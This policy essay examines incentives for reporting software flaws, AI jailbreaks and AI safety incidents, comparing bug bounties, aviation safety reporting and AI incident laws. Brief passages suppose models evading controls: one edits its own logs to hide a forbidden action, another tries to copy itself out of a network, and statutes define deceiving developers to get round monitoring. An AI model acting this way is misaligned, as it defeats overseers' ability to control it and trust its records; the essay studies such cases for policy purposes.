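The maintainers of curl, a free tool that moves data across the internet, received so many worthless AI-written reports during 2025 that they closed their bounty on February 1, 2026. In March they went back to taking reports through the bounty platform HackerOne. Their lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports then arrived at about double the 2025 rate, but most were now good, and 15% to 16% identified a real vulnerability, at least as high a share as before AI. By May curl was receiving more than one report a day (Stenberg, 2026; Willison, 2026), which at that rate means about one real vulnerability a week.

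Closing the bounty removed the financial reason to send junk reports, but better AI tools may also explain the improvement. The tools were improving over the same months, and the Linux kernel's reports improved too. Tarreau said the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day in about two years, and that most were now correct.

Larger companies have also struggled. GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bounty into a public and a private program in July 2026, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026). In October, Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty because invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic,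 2026). *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) recounts that Google had warned in March about reports of bugs that didn't exist.

An AI regulator that rewarded the first report of each incident could also be flooded with reports, and would have to pay people to read them.

### Telling the vendor first

Under coordinated disclosure, a finder tells the vendor about a flaw privately and publishes the details after a fixed period, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The delay gives the vendor time to protect its customers, and the deadline stops the vendor from putting off a fix indefinitely.

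The best evidence that publication speeds repairs comes from records from the early 2000s. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) used them to show that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. The study measured the effect of publication itself, but a vendor that expects to rush after publication has some reason to start earlier. Project Zero's figures are consistent with this. Vendors fixed about 93% of the flaws it reported under its deadline from 2019 to 2021, and their average time to fix a flaw fell from about 80 days to 52. However, Project Zero has no comparison group without a deadline, and vendors may take a report from Google more seriously than one from a stranger.

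A deadline can't do much to speed up maintainers who are already working as fast as they can. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic lets selected organizations use its Mythos models to find flaws in important software. By May 22, 2026, the project had reported 530 flaws, of which 75 had been patched, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the disclosure group disclose.io. The share was low partly because some of the reports were recent and vendors had had little time to respond. Still, Anthropic said the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and patching flaws.

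Coordinated disclosure also assumes that a flaw will stay secret until the fix is ready. Under the Linux kernel's guidance, people who find a bug with AI should now treat it as already public, because several researchers often find the same one on the same day. They should still not post code that triggers it.

### Flaws in AI models

Bounties for AI models are often for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer all ten test questions about biological and chemical dangers. Participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement, so they could not threaten to publish if OpenAI was slow to respond. In March 2026 OpenAI opened a broader public program for safety flaws, such as ways for an outsider to hijack an AI agent, but it left ordinary jailbreaks to private campaigns.

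Anthropic opened a HackerOne program in mid-2026 for jailbreaks that unlock the hacking abilities of its Claude Fable 5 model. At about the same time, it published a draft scale, from 0 to 4, for rating how serious such jailbreaks are. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it leaves to the attacker and how easily others could learn the technique. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero, whatever its other features. A finding's score can therefore fall to zero once ordinary models offer the same help, so if a program paid by this scale, finders would have another reason to report quickly.

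Legal risk can outweigh a bounty. If a researcher sees a 5% chance of $100,000 in legal costs, reporting a flaw for a $3,000 bounty loses $2,000 on average. A safe harbor that cuts the chance to 1% would make it an average gain of $2,000.

Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main computer-crime law. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover someone who tests a model for dangerous answers instead of security flaws. Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that developers' own promises also mostly protected security research. They asked developers to protect safety research too, and not to close the accounts of people doing it in good faith. In January 2026 HackerOne published a similar standard promise, but it protects researchers only where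 a company adopts it.

US copyright law can also forbid bypassing a technical lock. There is an exemption for good-faith security research, but it needs renewing every three years. Petitions for the 2027 to 2030 term were due in August 2026, according to *Policy Pulse*. In the previous round, in 2024, the Copyright Office declined to recommend a separate exemption for research on AI models.

A single flaw may affect several companies' models. Zou and colleagues (2023) found that jailbreaks they had developed on freely available models also worked on commercial ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and they warned the companies before publishing. A researcher seeking a bounty has less reason to warn every company, because one developer may pay for the report and its confidentiality terms may forbid telling the others. In 2025 Longpre and others proposed a shared center that would pass each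 report to every developer affected. A first-to-report rule could then credit the first report to the center, so that researchers would not lose money by warning all the developers.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It released Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to trusted Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

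Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on a call with White House officials about an unrelated subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. He also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading developers' models.

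Other accounts disagree with parts of this. The Miami Herald reports that Amazon told the government before it told Anthropic. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said the company was answering a government request for feedback. Herrera and Nolan give the most detail, but their account of the calls comes from people familiar with Amazon, so it remains uncertain whom Amazon told first. Either way, Anthropic can't have had much of a head start, because the government knew about the jailbreak two days after the release.

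At least five other companies also called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. An official said the government had already spent hours trying to persuade the company. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It suspended access by all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

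The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. Presidential adviser David Sacks said that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to American Banker's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order*. In Axios' *They screwed us*, a source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the issue. The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos.

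The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who had read Amazon's report, also thought the order was unjustified. She argued in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that removing the behavior would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's new safeguard blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often.

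### Going to the government before the developer has responded

Amazon's report got a much faster response than a 90-day deadline would have, which is an advantage if a developer is ignoring a danger or an attack is already under way. But officials had to judge the finding within about a day, with no agreed measure of severity. *Policy Pulse* noted that the order had no published technical threshold and no visible way to appeal. Officials would have had more evidence if the report had come with the developer's reply and a test of whether other models could do the same. Anthropic said on the evening of the order that other public models could find the same flaws, but it did not publish its detailed test results until June 30.

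Anthropic has since promised to notify the government quickly when it identifies significant jailbreaks. Whether other developers would volunteer the same information depends on how the government treats those that do. In the earlier example, with F at 100 and R at 70, a company reports if h exceeds about 5.7% a week. Suppose a suspension costs the company 60. If the government suspends the model regardless of who reports the problem, F and R both rise by 60 and the threshold rises to about 7.7%, so the company is more likely to keep quiet. If the government spares developers that report first and start on a fix, only F rises, and the threshold falls to about 1.9%.

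## Aviation: immunity for reporting within ten days

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic control clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

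The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of that crash, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Since April 1976 it has collected aviation workers' reports of mistakes and hazards. It is a safe harbor with a deadline rather than a first-to-report rule, because it protects people who report within ten days even if someone else reported first or the regulator already knows.

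### What happens to a report

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates US aviation and can fine pilots or suspend their licenses. When it started a voluntary reporting program in 1975, it recognized that this role would discourage people from reporting, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, by the pilots' association AOPA. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to receive the reports. Most of the program's analysts are former or current pilots, controllers and mechanics, and NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

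Suppose a pilot mishears a clearance and descends 1,000 feet too low. The pilot fills in a form, online or on paper, that has a strip at the top for a name and contact details. Two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the name still on it. If it reveals an urgent hazard, NASA removes the identifying details and alerts whoever can fix the problem.

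An analyst may phone the pilot with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it as proof of filing and keeps no copy. It adds the most useful reports, with names removed, to a public database and destroys the originals.

The current rules are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA can't use the pilot's report as evidence, but it may still hear about the descent from a controller. If it then finds that the pilot broke a rule, it will not impose a fine or a suspension, provided that:

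- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

Pilots can file as many reports as they like, but the FAA can still record a violation even when it waives the penalty. That record rules out another waiver for five years.

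A company that reports itself usually makes a penalty more likely, but the pilot doesn't, because the FAA never sees the report. Filing is more like buying insurance. If a suspension would cost $20,000 in pay and there is a 1% chance that the FAA will learn about the descent, spending half an hour on the form saves the pilot $200 on average. The waiver might make some pilots slightly less careful, but it covers only mistakes, not deliberate violations.

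The waiver gives a report filed on day nine the same protection as one filed on day one, even if the FAA calls on day three, so it does not reward speed within the ten days. Ten days for the report and a week for screening would have been quick enough at Dulles, leaving more than three weeks to warn other airlines, but would be much too slow for a danger that spreads within hours.

### Two programs where it matters what the regulator knows

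Airlines and other aviation companies can report their own violations under the FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024). Suppose an airline discovers it has been flying a plane with an overdue inspection. It pays no penalty if it tells the FAA within 24 hours of detecting the problem and before the FAA learns of it some other way. The violation must not be reckless or intentional, and the airline must stop it immediately and agree on a lasting fix.

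The first notice can be brief. The written report is normally due within ten business days of the FAA's response, or 30 calendar days if the fix takes longer to work out. The notice works like a marker, except that the airline is trying to report before the FAA discovers the problem, rather than before other airlines report. The airline doesn't need to be sure it broke a rule, because the FAA closes the case if it didn't. The FAA's *Interim Guidance for Accepting a Voluntary Self-Disclosure* (2026) lets some airlines report through their own safety management systems but keeps both timing conditions.

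The FAA may accept a report from an airline that misses the 24-hour deadline, but if it rejects the report because the airline did not meet the conditions, it can use the whole report as evidence. Suppose the airline's loss is 10 if its report is accepted, 70 if its report is rejected, and 100 if it is caught. On the first day, missing the deadline could add 60 to the airline's loss, far more than another day of investigation is likely to be worth. After that, the airline is in the same position as the company in the earlier example, which keeps quiet unless the chance of exposure is above about 5.7% a week. Like the Antitrust Division's promptness rule, the 24-hour limit may therefore discourage late reports.

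Employees have a separate program, described in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020). They report to a committee with one representative each from the company, the FAA and the employees (often from a union). If the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action and the company can't use the report to discipline the employee, who may still need extra training. The committee excludes reckless or deliberate violations, and reports that appear to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or falsified records.

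A report is sole-source if the FAA has no other evidence of the event. Sole-source reports have no time limit. If a controller has also reported the event, the committee can consider how late the employee's report was, but it can still accept the report if that is best for safety. Earlier versions of the program had strict time limits. The trade publication AIN (2017) reported that the FAA planned to loosen the push for reports within 24 hours, although a senior official thought it worked well for flight operations.

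Dropping the limit makes sense when a mechanic realizes months later that a repair was wrong. With a strict deadline, the mechanic would have little reason to report the mistake, and the FAA might never learn of it. The rule still gives employees some reason to hurry, because a late report is safest while nobody else has reported the event.

Employees also don't need to report before their colleagues do. If a captain's report names the first officer, the committee can invite the first officer to report too, and it treats both reports alike. A first officer who declines may face an FAA investigation.

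| Program | Who reports | Time limit | If the FAA already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Any individual | Ten days to qualify for the waiver | The waiver still applies |
| Voluntary disclosure | Airlines and other aviation companies | 24 hours | Normally no credit |
| Employee action programs | Employees of participating companies | None for sole-source reports | The committee may count lateness against the employee |

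If the FAA learns of an airline's violation from an employee's report to the committee, it can make an exception and still accept a disclosure from the airline. Like DOJ's 120-day exception, this gives managers less reason to discourage employees from reporting.

### Two million reports and what they changed

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. It now usually receives more than 10,000 a month and has received more than 2.3 million in total. NASA has sent more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports.

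NASA's *Supporting Statement* projected about 126,000 ASRS reports for 2025, 85% of them copies that airlines would forward from their own reporting programs. ASRS therefore depends heavily on employees being willing to tell their employers about mistakes. Processing costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report.

Some ASRS reports have led to small changes. A pilot reported that a patch of concrete beside a runway at Los Angeles looked like a taxiway but led nowhere. The airport agreed to enlarge the X painted on the concrete and move the X closer to the runway. Another report led the FAA to correct a chart that showed a holding pattern in the wrong direction. ASRS reports also contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activities during critical parts of a flight.

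NASA can't order anyone to fix anything. It acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented, so the case for ASRS rests on examples like these and on the opinions of people who use it.

Reports are also a poor guide to how often something happens. The FAA warns against using them to measure trends, because nobody checks most of them and many incidents go unreported. Even senior pilots' estimates of how far a plane dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data. If reports of near collisions at an airport doubled, near collisions might have doubled too, or more pilots there might have heard about the waiver.

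According to AOPA, pilots often file reports to get the waiver. The waiver is most useful when someone else has probably noticed the mistake, so ASRS may receive too few reports of mistakes that nobody else saw. The FAA believes that the waiver has become a less common motive for filing as people have come to trust the system.

Coverage can be much better when an event leaves physical evidence and several groups report it. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the FAA's reporting systems, which draw on at least ten sources besides the main one.

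### Why near misses are worth collecting

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine US industries: aviation, nuclear power, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They chose industries with well-established reporting systems and did not weigh costs against benefits, so their study is better evidence of how such systems work than of whether a new one would succeed.

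Near misses matter mainly because there are so many of them. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate suggests near misses may be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. As happened at Dulles, a regulator that hears only about harm learns of a hazard only after someone is hurt, even when earlier near misses could have revealed it.

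But a company has little reason to report a near miss. No victim will report it first, and getting caught may do the company little harm. Suppose the chance of exposure is 1% a week, getting caught would mean a loss of 20, and another week of investigation is worth 1. Waiting a week then brings an expected loss of at most 0.2 and a gain of at least 1, so the company would not report even if reporting carried no penalty. Lower penalties alone can't solve this. The authority would have to require a report, accept a very short notice or offer the company something in return.

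Wei and Heim suggest that mandatory reporting of serious harm may need to be paired with voluntary reporting of near misses and other problems. They found a consensus that people who report their own near misses should not be punished. The AI incident laws of 2025 and 2026 still do not fully cover near misses.

A near-miss system also needs a clear definition of what must be reported. When US rules were unclear about which safety documents carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that a problem was safety-related. One later recalled vehicles for the problem the regulator had identified.

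### How far the comparison with AI holds

Copying ASRS has already failed in the railroad industry, which resembles aviation more than AI does. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for US railroads, but only 23 of about 800 had joined by 2022, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. A trusted recipient and a promise of confidentiality were not enough to persuade most railroads to join.

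AI developers would probably be even harder to persuade. Airlines use the same airports and many of the same aircraft, so a warning about a confusing chart helps all of them and reveals little about the airline that sent it. A developer's account of how its model escaped a test environment might reveal how the company trains and tests its models. Wei and Heim note that developers have been reluctant to share such details, and that competition may discourage voluntary reports.

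Removing names would also protect a frontier developer much less than a pilot. Thousands of pilots could have misread the same chart, but only a few companies train the most capable models, and the size of the model or the date of the test might be enough to identify the company. NASA could remove more details, but that would make the report less useful. Until 1995 it removed even the make and model of the aircraft from its database.

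The waiver would also be worth less in AI, because a pilot who drifts off course has usually broken a federal rule, while an AI near miss may break none. An engineer who reports a near miss has no license to lose and may fear the employer more than the regulator. The aviation employee programs address that fear by limiting company discipline and often giving a union a seat on the committee, but AI companies have almost no unions.

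The comparison works better for deployers. Thousands of businesses use the same few AI models, much as many airlines fly the same types of aircraft. If a nurse noticed that a model had misread a drug dose, a report could leave out the hospital's name but still identify the model, so other hospitals would know what to check. Such a system would miss most of what happens at developers before they release a model, including the discovery of dangerous capabilities.

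## AI incident laws in California, New York, the European Union and Washington

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents, though some of these laws are not yet in effect. The White House also demanded reports in October 2026, but named no penalty for refusing. All five set deadlines, as breach laws do, and none rewards a developer for reporting before someone else does.

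### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The full text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It classes a frontier developer as large if the developer and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million.

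Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

- Someone accesses, changes or takes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
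- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. An AI agent's cyberattack that did $900 million of damage and injured nobody would probably be below both thresholds.

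The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The first report can be brief, with the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The developer can amend it later, which lowers b as NIS2's early warning does.

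Members of the public can report incidents too. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. Reports are exempt from the state's public records law, though the office or the Attorney General can pass them to lawmakers, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The office's first anonymized summary of incidents is due on January 1, 2027.

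A large frontier developer that fails to report can owe up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the act sets no fine for them.

In the earlier example, where F was $100 million and R was $70 million, the maximum fine raises F to $101 million. The company then reports if the weekly chance of exposure is above about 5.5%, compared with 5.7% without the fine. The fine could do more to hurry a company that already plans to report. The company in the breach example, whose cost of reporting was $40 million, gained only $0.6 million by waiting another week. A $1 million fine for lateness would outweigh that gain if it were certain, but not if the state imposed it only half the time.

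The advocacy group ARI objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. These sources already make up h, so the law adds little to a silent developer's risk of exposure.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) view SB 53 more favorably in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They see the law as a way to collect evidence for later policy by having companies disclose their safety practices and the state check those disclosures. But they argue that California still has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also expect the state's early decisions, including how it triages incident reports, to affect for years how it manages AI risks. One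 of the writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and two other contributors have joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Seventy-two hours in New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It copies California's four kinds of critical safety incident and its 24-hour rule, but shortens the ordinary deadline to 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), this period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

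Illinois followed in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same four kinds of incident and also allows 72 hours to report, but only a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred starts the period. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with many duties starting in 2028. The section on incident reports sets no later date, so those reports are probably required from January 2027.

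Suppose that on Monday, June 7, 2027, an engineer finds that a model working inside the company has edited its own activity logs to hide a forbidden action. By 9 a.m. on Wednesday, June 9, the safety team has enough evidence to reasonably believe this is a critical safety incident. A committee formally agrees at 9 a.m. on Monday, June 21.

In Illinois, the report would be due by 9 a.m. on Saturday, June 12. New York's deadline should be the same, although the law does not specify which of its two triggers prevails, and a developer might argue for June 24. That argument is weak, because the reasonable-belief trigger would then almost never matter. In California, the report would be due on June 24 if the company discovered the incident when the safety team formed its belief, or July 6 if the company discovered it only when the committee agreed. SB 53 doesn't define discovery, so a developer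 has more to gain from a slow committee in California than in Illinois or New York.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) limits fines for large frontier developers to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Illinois General Assembly's bill set the same limits. New York's original limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In the earlier example, a $10 million fine would have lowered the threshold for reporting from 5.7% a week to about 4.3%, and a $30 million fine would have lowered it to about 2.8%. The current $3 million maximum lowers it only to about 5.2%.

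Illinois developers must send each incident report to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, who is the only official who can sue them for a penalty. Aviation's reporting system, by contrast, keeps pilots' reports from the FAA. New York's office must consider forwarding reports to the Attorney General but doesn't have to forward them.

Illinois was also the first state to require large developers to hire independent auditors every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Starting in 2028, the auditors will check whether a developer follows its published safety framework, which must cover how it identifies and responds to incidents. An auditor might therefore find an incident that the developer did not disclose, but the act does not require the auditor to report it to the state.

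All three states may let developers satisfy their incident rules by following a federal standard, if the state accepts it as at least equivalent. The standard can be a guidance document. A developer that chooses this option violates state law if it fails to meet the federal standard, so voluntary federal guidance could become binding. New York would still require copies of the federal reports, and Illinois would accept only a standard that includes independent audits.

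### Two sets of duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems, which are AI products for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring or running a power grid.

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. The act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026.

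A Code of Practice turns "without undue delay" into specific deadlines. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among its signatories. Signing is voluntary, but the underlying duty is not, and a company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must show that it complies in some other way. The deadline depends on what happened:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
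- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Signatories must also tell the businesses and people who use their models how to report incidents.

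If a thief copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, a signatory would have to report the theft within five days, but California, New York and Illinois would not require it to report the theft as a critical safety incident.

The provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, must report serious incidents to the national regulator within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The deadline is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the regulator.

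Suppose a gas company uses an AI system to control pipeline pressure, and a fault in the system kills a worker. The gas company has to tell both the system's maker and the regulator, so the maker can expect the regulator to hear about the death within days. In the waiting condition, h is then close to 100% a week. The American state laws don't impose such a duty on deployers.

The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026. EU negotiators agreed in 2026 to delay them until December 2, 2027 for most uses, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws.

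### The White House demand

In September 2026, Axios reported in *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* that the administration's new framework for advanced AI had no process for publicly reporting incidents caused by unreleased models. On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. This prompted the first action by the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

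The task force told AI companies to disclose security incidents involving their models immediately and to fix them. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) cites an Axios report that the task force called both steps a national security obligation and said they were not voluntary. The task force did not explain in its statement how it would enforce them. It formally adopted its charter the following week, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

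A task force's statement is not a law or regulation, so a company that ignored it would face a penalty only if some other rule also required the report. But the government has other ways to put pressure on companies that don't report. In June it had used export controls to make Anthropic switch off two models within hours. A developer that fears similar treatment may treat the demand as binding.

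The task force may also have begun to offer companies an incentive to report. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the task force urged agencies in November to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. Emergent sells app-building software, so its account needs confirmation from a stronger source. Even if the account is right, agencies could ignore the advice, and following it would not protect companies from private lawsuits or state penalties.

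Other federal guidance on AI incidents is voluntary. A 2024 guide to generative AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) suggests that organizations record and report incidents. The National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published joint advice that year on running AI systems securely, and CISA's 2025 playbook explains how companies can share information about AI security incidents.

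Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would improve how the government tracks AI security and safety incidents, but Congress has not passed it. In November the task force discussed how to get critical industries to report AI-powered cyberattacks, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). Such reports would come mainly from the victims of the attacks.

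### Does any regime reward an early report?

| Regime | Trigger | Harm threshold | Deadline | Who may report | Confidentiality | Benefit for reporting early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (binding) | Discovering the incident | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Developers must; the public may | Exempt from public records law | None |
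| New York (binding from January 2027) | Determination or reasonable belief | Same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Developers must; the public may | Exempt from public records law | None |
| Illinois (probably binding from January 2027) | Reasonable belief | Same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Developers must; the public may | Exempt from public records law | None |
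| EU, most capable models (binding; Code voluntary) | Learning that the model was involved | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days under the Code | Providers must; users can alert them | Officials must protect trade secrets | None |
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Becoming aware of the incident | Serious harm | 2 to 15 days for providers; immediately for deployers | Providers and deployers must | Officials must protect trade secrets | Possibly a lower fine |
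| White House demand (no stated penalty) | A security incident involving a model | None reported | Immediately | AI companies | None reported | Possibly less regulatory liability |

None of the three state laws reduces the fine for self-reporting. Each bases the fine on how severe the violation was. A court might treat a late report as a less severe violation than no report, but the laws don't require it to.

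The three laws also have no safe harbor for what a report reveals, whereas CIRCIA limits the use of a company's report to punish it. If a large developer's account of an incident shows that it broke its own published safety framework, the state can fine it separately for that. The laws' federal-standard option is a kind of safe harbor, but it protects developers that follow the standard, whether or not they report first.

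For high-risk systems, the EU comes closest to rewarding companies that report incidents. When national authorities set a fine, the AI Act requires them to consider whether the company reported its own violation. But if they treat a legally required report as neutral, as regulators do under the GDPR, an incident report would not reduce the fine.

Confidentiality may therefore speed up reporting more than the fines do. If a confidential channel removed 25 of the 45 that publicity, lawsuits and help to rivals add to R in the earlier example, the threshold would fall to about 2.6% a week, a much bigger change than a $1 million fine produces. The benefit would be smaller if developers expected leaks. Even when a report is exempt from public records requests, someone suing the company can still ask a court for the same facts.

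### What the thresholds leave out

In the earlier near miss, a routine filter stopped a model from copying itself out of a company's network. No one died or was injured, so three of California's four categories don't apply. The fourth applies only if the model used deception against its developer and the episode showed materially increased catastrophic risk. If the model made the attempt openly, the developer would not have to report it.

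A newly found capability fits the definition of an incident even less. A developer whose tests show that its model can break into water utilities has no incident to report, so even the 24-hour rule does not apply.

The state may still learn about this capability in another way. Large frontier developers must send California a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model. But a developer that makes a finding the day after sending one quarterly summary could wait three months to report it in the next, and smaller frontier developers don't have to send these summaries.

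Lawmakers chose these limits deliberately. Amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm, according to a California Legislature analysis. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the requirement of death or bodily injury was a late addition to the categories for model weights and loss of control. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was also broader, covering stolen weights or a model acting without a user's request if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

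There are good reasons for a narrow threshold. A death is much easier to identify than an increase in risk, so companies and regulators are less likely to disagree about whether the law required a report. A broad threshold could also bring in hundreds of trivial reports, a problem bug bounties have struggled with, and a new state office with a small staff could miss a serious one among them.

A broad reporting duty could also discourage testing. If each report cost $20,000 to prepare and a week of tests produced 50 unusual results, reporting them all would cost $1 million. SB 53 reduces this problem by excluding deception in tests designed to provoke it. Detailed reports of dangerous capabilities would give thieves another reason to break into state offices.

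But because the threshold is narrow, the duty mainly covers events that are hard to hide. If an AI-run cyberattack killed 60 people, the chance of exposure might be 50% a week, and the company in the earlier example would report at once even without a law. For the blocked escape attempt, the chance might be 1% a week, so the company would stay silent, and the law would probably allow it to. The duty still has some value after a visible disaster, because the public might see the deaths without knowing that a model was involved.

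The visa applications and the break-in at Hugging Face also injured nobody, so a regulator that waited for deaths could have missed both. If near misses are as common in AI as in other industries, most of the lessons would come from the excluded events.

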